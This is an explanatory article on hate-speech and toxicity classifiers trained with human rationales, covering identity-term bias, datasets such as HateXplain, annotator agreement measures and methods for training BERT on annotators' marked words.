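# Hate-speech and toxicity classifiers trained on human rationales or named concepts

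## What is a rationale-annotated hate-speech classifier, and why build one?

A hate-speech or toxicity classifier is a program that takes a post or comment and returns a label, such as "hateful", or a score for how toxic readers would probably find it. Websites use the output to remove posts or to choose which ones a human moderator sees first. Most such programs learn from labels alone. People sort thousands of posts into hateful and harmless, and training adjusts the program to match their labels. For a rationale-annotated classifier, the same people also mark the words in a post that led them to the label, called the rationale, and training uses these words alongside the label.

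"Gay people are gross and universally terrible" is hateful and "I am a gay person, ask me anything" is not, but a classifier trained only on labels can give both a high toxicity score simply because both contain "gay". Early models at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online discussion, made a similar mistake, giving "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw on sentences like these, built from templates with a slot for the name of a group. A rationale identifies which words make the hateful sentence toxic, which a "toxic" label alone does not.

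### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that the speaker means as an insult or humiliation to its members. Offensive language, in their scheme, is roughly crude language that doesn't attack a group, such as quoted rap lyrics, or words that some African Americans use in everyday talk and that would be slurs from an outsider. Toxic comments don't have to target a group either. Dixon and colleagues' annotators looked for comments rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. So "you are an idiot" is toxic, and most people would call it offensive, but it is not hate speech.

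Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) make about the same distinction between offensive language and hate speech in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They treat offensive language as confrontational, rude or aggressive content, and hate speech as content that targets people for their social identity.

Hate-speech datasets define their labels differently. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares six of them. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset counts a tweet as hate speech if it uses a sexist or racial slur, while Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that no single word, however offensive, is enough to make a tweet hate speech. Waseem and Hovy also have a "sexism" class, which Fortuna and colleagues count as a form of hate speech, but Davidson and colleagues' annotators tended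 to rate sexist words as merely offensive and racist or homophobic ones as hateful. Labels can also be inconsistent within a dataset. Jigsaw's public set of Wikipedia comments treats "identity hate" as a kind of toxicity, yet Fortuna and colleagues found 54 comments in it labelled as identity hate but not as toxic. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares 23 papers, some of which treat toxicity as a type of offensive language and others offensive language as a type of toxicity.

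The choice of definition matters because a classifier learns whichever one its annotators used. Fortuna and colleagues ran the same classifier, unchanged, on all six datasets, and its accuracy on posts labelled "hate speech" varied a good deal between them. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of how researchers build these datasets, cites earlier findings that varying definitions make classifiers transfer badly. Definitions also affect how to read a bias result. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), the dataset on which much of the later research rests, merges hateful and offensive posts into a single "toxic" class when testing for bias, so its bias figures cover offensive posts as well as hate speech.

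### How identity-term bias arises

Dixon and colleagues traced the high score for "I am a gay man" to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They counted how often words for social groups appeared in the toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below shows the first figure divided by the second.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
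| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic:

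$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic}) \, P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} \approx \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$

The 0.58 is approximate because the inputs are rounded. A classifier that called every comment with "gay" in it toxic would be right more often than wrong. The networks that Dixon and colleagues trained could take context into account, but training only corrects mistakes, and the data had too few harmless comments about gay people for this mistake to add much to the training error.

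To fix this, they added training data: 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms and were assumed to be harmless. This cut the gap between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, summed across terms, by about 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the gain came from balancing the data rather than adding more of it. But the method needs a list of terms drawn up in advance (theirs had 51), and it treats a word such as "black" or "white" the same way however people use it.

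*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same skew in a far larger collection. Annotators rated 8.00% of 1.8 million online forum comments as toxic, but 28.38% of those that mentioned homosexuality. The rate was also above average for comments that mentioned men (15.03%) or women (13.68%), so in this kind of data, the mere mention of a group helps somewhat to predict a toxic rating.

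They then tested two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, one from before the data-balancing remedy and one from after it. One test paired a harmless template sentence containing "homosexual" with a toxic sentence about some other group. The older version gave the toxic sentence the higher score only 43% of the time, worse than chance, while the newer one did so 91% of the time. For "gay" the figures were 57% and 84%. On real comments, the gains were clear for short comments, where Jigsaw had put most of the new data, but slight over comments of all lengths. Scores for groups that had received no new harmless examples, such as Black and Asian people, did not improve. Both versions are old, and Perspective is due to shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

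Besides skewed data, Borkan and colleagues list the make-up of a site's users, annotators' prejudices and the way researchers choose which comments to label as possible sources of bias. Davidson and colleagues found that some annotators made the same mistake as the classifier. They labelled as hate speech a tweet that objected to a sports team's name, itself a slur, probably because they skimmed the tweet and saw the word. The classifier flagged a gay man's tweet welcoming an openly queer actor in a leading role, but passed as harmless a tweet that contained no slur and denied non-Protestants the right to be alive in the United States.

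### Tokens and attention weights

Dixon and colleagues used convolutional networks, an older design. Most of the classifiers in later research are transformers, very often BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A transformer cuts a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer rebuilds every token's vector with the help of a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the post:

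$\text{mixture} = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_L v_L, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad a_1 + \dots + a_L = 1$

Here $v_i$ is the information that token *i* contributes and $a_i$ is its attention weight. BERT places an artificial marker at the start of the post and computes the label from the marker's final vector. The attention weights from that marker to the words therefore look like a ready-made indication of which words affected the label.

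The standard small BERT has 12 layers with 12 "heads" in each, and every head assigns its own attention weights to the words in a post. That gives 144 sets of weights per post, so researchers have to choose which to use. Eilertsen and colleagues picked layer 8, head 7, after finding that layers 6 to 11 worked about equally well. A large attention weight on a word also does not prove that the word led the model to its label.

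### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A self-explaining classifier produces a reason as part of making its prediction. The reason may be a set of highlighted words, ideally "gross and universally terrible" for the hateful sentence above. Other classifiers score a post on named concepts, such as whether it dehumanises a group or calls for violence, and compute the label from those scores. A language model can also write a free-text explanation, such as "the post calls gay people disgusting as a group".

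Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to a finished classifier without changing it. The best-known method, LIME, deletes words from a post at random, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. LIME has the advantage of working on any label-only classifier. It can show that "gay" is raising a score, but it can't correct the problem. When a classifier produces its reasons during training, training can correct them.

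It is less clear whether correcting a classifier's reasons also corrects its labels. Mathew and colleagues show an antisemitic post for which LIME, applied to BERT, picked out several of the words that annotators had marked. BERT still classified the post as offensive, while the annotators had labeled it hate speech.

### From film reviews to hate speech

Collecting reasons with labels predates transformers and began as a way to save money. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko wanted to train a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using fewer examples. One of them went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, an average of between eight and nine per review.

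Their classifier was a linear one: it gave each word a weight and added the weights up. To use the rationales they made copies of each training review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original. For a favourable review *x* and its copy *v* the condition is

$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$

where *w* holds the word weights and μ sets how large the drop in confidence must be. (Training could break the condition at a cost.) With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the reviews already gave 91.7%. For three of the four annotators whom they timed, marking reasons roughly doubled the work; the fourth took more than four times as long.

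In one of their side experiments, which matters for hate speech, a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than an ordinary one trained on whole reviews, and even worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. The rationales were useful as hints about how to read the full text, but were a poor substitute for it.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then modeled how an annotator chooses what to highlight. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification*, generated rationales with a program and found them just as helpful as human ones. If this holds more widely, gains from rationale training need not depend on knowledge that only human annotators have.

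Mathew and colleagues applied the method to hate speech, using about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. They wanted classifiers that could explain their decisions and treat the targets of hate more fairly, whereas Zaidan and colleagues had wanted accuracy on a small budget. Their interest in explanations came partly from the "right to explanation" that they read in European data-protection law.

### The hypothesis

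A classifier trained on why a post is hateful should rely less on which group the post mentions. If it learns only from the label that "Gay people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic, it may associate any word in the sentence with toxicity, including "gay". If an annotator has marked only "gross and universally terrible" as the reason for the label, training can push the classifier to rely on those words instead. It should then give lower toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention gay people, while still giving the hateful one a high score. The same reasoning applies to other spurious cues, such as swear words. A classifier that shows good reasons for its scores should also be more useful to a moderator than one that gives only a score.

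This could go wrong in two ways. First, hate speech by definition has a target, so a careful annotator may well mark "gay people" as part of the reason, and training would then strengthen the association it was meant to weaken. In HateXplain, "white" is among the three content words that annotators highlighted most often in offensive posts. Second, annotators mark nothing in harmless posts, which are where identity-term bias does its damage. Eilertsen and colleagues switch off the rationale part of training for every post labelled normal, so their classifier would still learn from "I am a gay person, ask me anything" only through its label.

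## What do the datasets record, and do annotators agree on the reasons?

Much of the research on rationale-trained hate-speech classifiers uses one English dataset, HateXplain. Mathew and colleagues built it from 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Each post has a class (hateful, offensive or normal) and a list of the groups it targets. In hateful and offensive posts, annotators also marked the words that were their reasons for the label.

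### Building HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues merged three word lists from earlier hate-speech research and used them to search a 1% random sample of tweets from January 2019 to June 2020 and an existing collection of Gab posts. This finds far more hate speech than choosing posts at random would, but it also ties the labels to particular words from the start. They kept emojis but removed reposts, duplicates and anything with a link, picture or video, since annotators might not have been able to see what those linked or illustrated posts referred to.

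The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In a pilot, 621 workers labelled 20 posts each, and Mathew and colleagues kept 253 of those workers for the main task. Three workers then labelled each post, which received a class or target group only if at least two of them chose it. Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis the 919 posts on which all three workers chose different classes.

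| Platform | Hateful | Offensive | Normal | Undecided | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 5,227 | 3,152 | 2,044 | 670 | 11,093 |
| Twitter | 708 | 2,328 | 5,770 | 249 | 9,055 |
| Both | 5,935 | 5,480 | 7,814 | 919 | 20,148 |

About 47% of the Gab posts are hateful, against 8% of the tweets, and 88% of all the hateful posts come from Gab. Labelling every Gab post hateful and every tweet normal would give the right class for 57% of the decided posts, compared with 41% for labelling every post normal. A classifier can therefore gain a good deal of accuracy just by recognising how people write on Gab, which is a spurious cue.

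Mathew and colleagues kept only the target groups that appeared in at least 100 posts, which left ten: African, Islam, Jewish, Gay, Women, Refugee, Arab, Caucasian, Hispanic and Asian. Hateful posts most often target Black people, Muslims and Jews, and offensive posts most often target women, Black people and gay people. Sexual and gender minorities other than gay people appeared in too few posts to be kept. The list that workers chose from had no separate entry for disabled people, although an insult that mocks people with learning disabilities is among the three content words that workers marked most often in offensive posts.

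If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label. Mathew and colleagues tried to send posts back to the people who had labelled them, but this was not always possible, so some of the rationales in HateXplain come from workers justifying a label that someone else chose.

The workers marked an average of 5.47 words in hateful posts and 5.48 in offensive ones. The average post in the dataset has 23.42 words (strictly, tokens), so they left roughly three-quarters of a typical post unmarked. In hateful posts, the words they marked most often were a slur for Black people, a slur for Jews and an old-fashioned spelling of "Muslims". At least one of these three words appears in 30% of hateful posts. In offensive posts, they most often marked a disability insult, a sexist insult and "white", at least one of which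 appears in 47% of those posts.

### Other datasets with human reasons

HateBRXplain has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. According to *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled each comment as offensive or not and marked the words that made it offensive. The offensive label therefore covers plain insults to politicians as well as hate speech.

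Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, added human rationales to existing collections of 6,004 Hindi tweets, 6,334 English tweets and 4,492 Telugu YouTube comments. The labels came from earlier research competitions, so here too the annotators were explaining labels they had not chosen. The average rationale contains between three and four marked words. Posts average about 19 words in Hindi and English but only 6.46 in Telugu, so a Telugu rationale can cover close to half the comment. A classifier that highlighted words at random would therefore match the human marks much more often in Telugu than in Hindi.

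The Toxic Spans task at SemEval-2021, a language-processing competition, covers toxicity, not hate speech. The organisers took comments that raters had already found toxic from Civil Comments, a public collection of online forum comments, and asked three crowd workers per comment to mark the toxic parts. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) lists the dataset's size as 10,629 comments. It also lists datasets with marked words in Vietnamese (11,056 posts), Persian (7,000), Tamil mixed with English (4,786) and Kannada mixed with English (1,097).

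MFTCXplain, a dataset made to test the moral reasoning of language models, has 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, English, Italian and Persian. Annotators labelled up to three moral categories in each tweet and marked the words behind each one. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. The marked words are therefore reasons for a moral label, whether or not the tweet is hateful. For example, "No one should suffer just because they're different" is labelled as not hateful but has words marked for "harm". In HateXplain the same sentence would have no marked words. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) extends the approach to a further set of Brazilian Portuguese posts.

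Other annotators write out their reasons. *BanHADEX* (Raquib, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) provides a short explanation for each of 19,203 Bangla YouTube comments, as well as labels for seven categories of hate and seven kinds of target. These appear to be the same comments that were released without explanations in *BANHATE* (Raquib, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025), since the number and dates are identical. For *BANHATE*, four undergraduates who were native speakers labelled 9,155 comments as hateful and 10,048 as not hateful. In Social Bias Frames, an English dataset from 2020, annotators also use free text to explain what a post implies about a group.

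In the table below, α is Krippendorff's alpha and κ is kappa, two measures of agreement. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Dataset | Posts | Language | Annotators | What they mark or write | Agreement on labels | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20,148 | English | 3 for labels, 2–3 for words | Words, in hateful and offensive posts | α 0.46 or 0.42 | α 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 7,000 | Portuguese | 2 experts | Words, in offensive comments | α 0.75 | α 0.62 |
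| X-MuTeST | 16,830 | Hindi, Telugu, English | 3 per language | Words, in hateful posts | – | κ 0.81–0.85 |
| BanHADEX | 19,203 | Bangla | 4 for the BANHATE labels | Short free-text explanation | κ 0.78 (BANHATE) | – |
| MFTCXplain | 3,000 | Portuguese, English, Italian, Persian | 2 for Portuguese, 1 for each other language | Words, for each moral category | κ above 0.6 for every moral category (Portuguese) | Overlap 0.55–0.63 (Portuguese) |
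| Toxic Spans | 10,629 | English | 3 | Toxic parts of toxic comments | – | κ 0.61 on 35 comments |
| Social Bias Frames | – | English | – | Free text on what a post implies about a group | – | – |

### What the agreement scores measure

If two people label posts by tossing coins, they will still agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

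$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$

$D_o$ is how often two annotators give different answers about the same post. $D_e$ is how often two answers would differ if all the answers were shuffled randomly among the posts. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

For HateXplain, $D_e$ follows roughly from the class shares. Of the decided posts, 31% are hateful, 28% offensive and 41% normal, so

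$D_e \approx 1 - (0.31^2 + 0.28^2 + 0.41^2) \approx 0.66$

Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46. That makes $D_o$ about 0.54 × 0.66, or 0.36, so two workers who read the same post put it in different classes more than a third of the time. Allowing for the 919 posts on which all three workers chose different classes, all three must have agreed on only about half of the posts. These are estimates, because they use the shares of the majority labels in place of the individual votes and treat every disagreement between classes as equally serious. Mathew and colleagues note that 0.46 is much higher than in other hate-speech datasets, but that is more a sign of low agreement in those datasets than of high agreement in HateXplain. Eilertsen and colleagues describe HateXplain's reliability as strong, which seems generous.

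Muscato and colleagues report 0.42 for the same labels. The difference could come from the 919 undecided posts, on which no two annotators agreed. If 0.42 covers all 20,148 posts, removing those 919 raises it to about 0.46.

Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the marked words in HateXplain. Workers marked words only in posts that a majority had already found hateful or offensive, which excluded many of the hardest cases, so this figure doesn't show that people agree better about reasons than about labels. If alpha was calculated word by word on these posts, and each worker marked 5.5 out of 23.4 words, then 0.49 means roughly that two workers have a little over three marked words in common, and each marked about two that the other did not.

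Agreement is higher in HateBRXplain, at 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for words. But that dataset uses expert annotators instead of crowd workers, two classes instead of three, and comments on a single subject, and any of these differences could explain the higher agreement. The number of classes probably matters a good deal, because people find offensive and hateful text hardest to tell apart.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement much as alpha does. Cohen's version compares two annotators and Fleiss' version handles more. Raquib and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for "hate" and 0.75 for "non-hate", which they average to 0.78. This is odd, because when there are only two labels, rejecting one means picking the other, so both should have the same kappa. Their figures for finer judgements are more informative. Annotators agreed less on whether a comment targets a group, a religion or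 a country (0.66 to 0.68) than on whether it is hateful, though their kappa for whether it is a personal insult was 0.83.

X-MuTeST reports the highest kappas for marked words in any of these datasets, 0.81 to 0.85, but they are hard to compare with the rest. Rehman and colleagues labelled every word in a non-hateful post "unmarked" by rule, so if their calculation includes those posts, part of the agreement is automatic. They also measured agreement after coaching the annotators and having them mark the data again, whereas the HateXplain workers never conferred.

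For the Portuguese tweets in MFTCXplain, Trager and colleagues use a simpler measure, the number of words that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one marked. The scores range from 0.55 to 0.63. They are not corrected for chance, and they were measured after a round of discussion that raised them. Agreement can't be measured for the English, Italian and Persian tweets because each had only one annotator.

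No agreement figure is available for the explanations in BanHADEX, and it isn't obvious how to compute one. Marked words are easy to count, but two explanations can give nearly the same reason with few words in common, such as "It calls the whole group criminals" and "it accuses them of theft as a people."

### Same label, different words

In the earlier example, "Gay people are gross and universally terrible", three annotators might all call the sentence hateful but mark different words as the reason. Anna marks "gross" and "terrible". Ben marks the whole phrase "gross and universally terrible". Carla marks "Gay people" and "gross". There are three common ways to merge their marks into one rationale. A majority or "hard" rationale keeps the words at least half of them marked. A union rationale keeps every word anyone marked. A "soft" rationale scores each word by the share of annotators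 who marked it.

| Word | Anna | Ben | Carla | Majority | Union | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | | | x | | x | 0.33 |
| people | | | x | | x | 0.33 |
| are | | | | | | 0 |
| gross | x | x | x | x | x | 1 |
| and | | x | | | x | 0.33 |
| universally | | x | | | x | 0.33 |
| terrible | x | x | | x | x | 0.67 |

The three agree completely on the label, but their marks have an alpha close to zero. Between them they made 21 decisions (seven words each) and marked a word nine times. Two of them differ on a given word 48% of the time on average, and the chance that two decisions drawn at random from the 21 would differ is

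$D_e = \frac{2 \times 9 \times 12}{21 \times 20} \approx 0.51$

which gives an alpha of about 0.07. One short sentence is far too little data for a serious estimate, but it shows that full agreement on a label can go with almost none on the reason.

The merging method also determines how much weight the identity term gets. The majority rationale leaves out "Gay", the union gives it the same weight as "gross", and the soft rationale gives it a third of the weight. A classifier would therefore learn from the same three people's annotations that "Gay" is part of what makes the sentence hateful if they are merged by union, but that it is not if they are merged by majority.

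Mathew and colleagues average the marks, as in the soft column, before turning them into training targets. Eilertsen and colleagues use a majority rule that keeps a word if at least 50% of the people who marked the post chose it. Some HateXplain posts have marks from only two people, so one person's choice is enough to keep a word, and the majority rationale becomes the union. If only Anna and Carla had marked the sentence above, "Gay" would be kept. How strictly the rule filters out identity terms therefore depends on how many workers marked the post.

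### Is disagreement noise or information?

Rehman and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as a problem to fix. The annotators reached 61–80% agreement in the first rounds, which many researchers would accept, but Rehman and colleagues thought this was too low for a dataset meant to support explanations. They held more guidance sessions and had the annotators go through the data again. This approach makes sense if each post has a correct set of words that a well-trained annotator will find.

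Muscato and colleagues think this assumption fails for hate speech. People's backgrounds, beliefs and values affect what they find offensive, and a majority vote discards these differences. They also cite earlier findings that people can agree on a label but justify it differently, or disagree on the label while pointing to the same evidence. They therefore keep the spread of opinion in the data, so a post might be labelled two-thirds hateful and one-third offensive, and each of its words would have a weight between 0 and 1. Classifiers they trained this way did better on many measures but not all.

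Both sides have a point, because annotators can mark different text for very different reasons. Anna and Ben disagree only on how much of a phrase to highlight. We can't infer anything about their values from whether they include "and universally", and a clear instruction would settle the disagreement. Trager and colleagues told their annotators to mark the smallest piece of text that conveys the moral sentiment, an instruction adapted from the HateBRXplain guidelines. Merging Anna's and Ben's marks into a soft rationale would preserve an unimportant difference.

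Carla's choice is harder to dismiss because she may hold that an insult becomes hate speech because of whom it attacks, and she is right by the definitions most of these datasets use. A discussion would probably end with either Carla dropping "Gay people" or the others adding it. Kappa would rise by the same amount either way, even if the group settled on the worse answer. High agreement after coaching is therefore good evidence that annotators can learn a rule, but weak evidence that the rule picks out the right words.

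The evidence for a label can also be redundant. "Gross" and "terrible" are each enough to justify the label, so a worker who marks only one has not made a mistake.

Some disagreement is error rather than a difference in perspective, as when annotators mistook a complaint about a sports team's name for hate speech. Averaging would reduce the weight of such a mistake without removing it. A soft rationale based on only three annotators is also a poor estimate of what readers in general think. If a third of all readers would mark "Gay", three readers picked at random would all leave it unmarked about 30% of the time ($(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$), and the word would then get a weight of zero.

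Showing annotators the same posts again some weeks later, without any discussion in between, could help separate the causes of disagreement. Careless marks should change between rounds, while considered ones should mostly stay the same. If the marks do stay the same, the choice of annotators matters a great deal, because a dataset labelled by four undergraduates will then contain those four students' views. Trager and colleagues collected information on their annotators' backgrounds so that others could look for this kind of bias, but most of their languages had only one annotator, so cultural differences can't be told apart from personal ones.

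### A second look at HateXplain's labels

If all three workers agreed on only about half of the posts, many of the majority labels must be open to dispute. Eilertsen and colleagues found such labels when they checked the errors of their own classifier, a version of BERT trained with HateXplain's rationales. It had apparently misclassified 597 of the 1,922 test posts (31.1%). Two researchers with experience of hate speech reviewed the 597 independently, and the review identified 335 (56.1%) as problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a social group, and some labelled hateful had no clear target. In others, the boundary between offensive and hateful seemed inconsistent.

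Eilertsen and colleagues then removed the 335 posts and retested the classifier. Accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814, and macro F1, which weights the three classes equally, rose from 0.682 to 0.796. They suggest the usual benchmark figures may understate how good the classifier is.

The increase is weak evidence for that, because removing a classifier's mistakes from a test set always raises its score. The classifier made 597 errors on 1,922 posts and got the other 1,325 right, an accuracy of 68.9%. Removing any 335 of the errors, even at random, leaves 1,325 correct out of 1,587, or 83.5%. The reported accuracy of 81.4% is slightly lower, perhaps because it averages several training runs that did not all make the same mistakes. Eilertsen and colleagues warn that the new scores are not comparable with those of other classifiers on the full test set, and that some of the 335 cases may be legitimate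 disagreements rather than errors.

It is tempting to divide 335 by 1,922 and conclude that 17% of HateXplain's labels are wrong. But the reviewers looked only at posts where the classifier and the workers disagreed. Among the 1,325 where they agreed, there may be many more doubtful labels, since a classifier trained on the workers' labels learns their habits too. If workers tend to call any post with a certain slur hateful, the classifier will do the same, and the wrong labels will look like correct predictions. The total depends heavily on this unexamined part of the test set:

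| Share of the other 1,325 posts that reviewers would find problematic | Problematic share of the whole test set |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 38% |

Even the 17% is a minimum only if one accepts all 335 judgements, and some of them may be wrong. The reviewers worked from a list of posts that the classifier had supposedly got wrong, with no ordinary posts mixed in. Anyone looking for bad labels in such a list will probably find some, particularly in a dataset where two workers often chose different classes. A post that one reader calls offensive and another hateful may be "problematic" under any label.

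Measuring the actual error rate would require a random sample from the whole dataset and several reviewers per post, none of whom see the original label or the classifier's prediction. If these reviewers disagreed with one another as often as the Mechanical Turk workers did, the problem would be more with the three classes than with careless labeling.

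## How is a classifier trained on human rationales?

A label-only classifier learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For each training post it computes a probability for hateful, offensive and normal, and the loss is

$L_{\text{label}} = -\log p_y$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. A classifier that gives all three classes the same probability has a loss of log 3, or about 1.1. One that is certain and right has a loss of 0. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little.

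Attention supervision adds a second term to this loss, which grows with the difference between the classifier's attention weights and the annotators' marks. HateXplain and the later Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) both use this method. Masked Rationale Prediction instead trains the model on the rationales first, as a separate task, and then trains it on the labels with the original loss. All three methods start from BERT and use the marks only in training, so the finished classifier takes just the text of a post as input.

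The same example will serve for all of them. Three annotators have called the sentence "those [group] people are vermin" hateful and marked these words:

| | those | [group] | people | are | vermin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

### HateXplain's attention target

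Mathew and colleagues start from the averages in the last row. Attention weights always add up to 1, but these averages add up to 2.33, so they can't serve as a target for attention as they stand. A function called softmax converts them:

$t_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}$

Here $m_i$ is the average mark for word *i*, $t_i$ is its share of the target, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Two temperatures give quite different targets for the example:

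| | those | [group] | people | are | vermin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| τ = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

At a temperature of 1, the target is rather flat. The word "those", which nobody marked, still gets more than a third of the weight of "vermin", which everybody marked. The problem is worse in longer posts. If all the annotators mark the same 5 words in a post of 23, those 5 words together get only 43% of the target at a temperature of 1, but 98% at 0.2. To address this, Mathew and colleagues chose the temperature using a validation set, a group of posts set aside for choosing settings.

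The temperature also affects the target weight of the identity term, "[group]", which two of the three annotators marked. Attention spread evenly over the five words would give each a weight of 0.2. With the same annotations, "[group]" gets slightly more than that at a temperature of 1 and less at a temperature of 0.2, where "vermin" gets most of the target attention.

Normal posts have no marked words, so their attention target is uniform. In "I am a gay person, ask me anything", each of the eight words has a target of 1/8. This method therefore uses harmless posts that mention a group, which SRA's rationale term does not. The training signal is weak, though, because even if "gay" gets no more attention than "anything", the information BERT takes from the word can still raise the toxicity score.

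The full loss is

$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{att}}, \qquad L_{\text{att}} = -\sum_i t_i \log a_i$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight from BERT's start marker to word *i* in the last layer. The attention term is smallest when the attention weights equal the target. Mathew and colleagues got the best classification with λ = 100, which is a very large weight. In the example, with a temperature of 0.2, the attention term is 1.61 if attention is even and 0.70 if it matches the target. Learning the target therefore takes about 91 off the total loss (100 × 0.91), while going from a blind guess to a perfect prediction of the label takes off 1.1. At least early on, this is mainly training in reproducing the annotators' marks.

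### Masked Rationale Prediction

Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, point out a weakness in HateXplain's target. If all three annotators had marked all five words, every average would be 1, softmax would give each word 0.2, and the target would be the same as for a harmless post. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because softmax depends only on the differences between the averages, which are all zero here. This problem is most likely with implicit hate speech, where no single word is insulting by itself and annotators tend to mark most of the sentence.

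The objection is correct, but it's hard to say how much it matters. Spreading attention evenly does not by itself make a classifier label a post "normal", and the label term in the loss still trains it to tell the two kinds of post apart. Kim and colleagues show implicit examples that the HateXplain method gets wrong and theirs gets right, but we can't tell from a few selected examples how common such errors are.

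Their alternative trains the model to predict the marks. They first merge the annotators' marks into one rationale, giving a word 1 if its average is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The example becomes 0 1 0 0 1. Words in normal posts all get 0, so the model learns directly that "gay" in a harmless post is not a reason to call it hateful.

When only two people marked words in a post, Kim and colleagues drop any word that just one of them chose, while Eilertsen and colleagues keep it. Classifiers trained with the two methods can therefore learn opposite marks for the same identity term from the same annotations.

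Training then has two stages. In the first, each token's vector $x_i$ is combined with a vector $r_i$ that stands for its mark, with one learned vector for "marked" and another for "unmarked". A random half of the marks are replaced with zeros to hide them:

$\text{input}_i = x_i + r_i \ \text{ if the mark is visible}, \qquad \text{input}_i = x_i \ \text{ if it is hidden}$

The model has to work out the hidden marks from the words and the remaining marks. Its loss covers only the hidden ones, a set called *M*:

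$L_{\text{MRP}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(\text{mark}_i \mid \text{all words, visible marks})$

Suppose training hides the marks for "[group]" and "vermin". The model receives all five words and the fact that "those", "people" and "are" are unmarked. If it gives "[group]" a 0.7 chance of being marked and "vermin" a 0.9 chance, the loss is −log 0.7 − log 0.9, or about 0.46. This resembles BERT's original training, in which the model predicted hidden words, except that here every word is visible and only the annotators' marks are hidden.

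In the second stage, Kim and colleagues replace the model's output layer with a new one for the three classes and train on the labels with the ordinary loss. The input no longer contains any marks. The rationales can affect the final classifier only through the weights BERT learned in the first stage, and nothing prevents second-stage training from undoing that effect.

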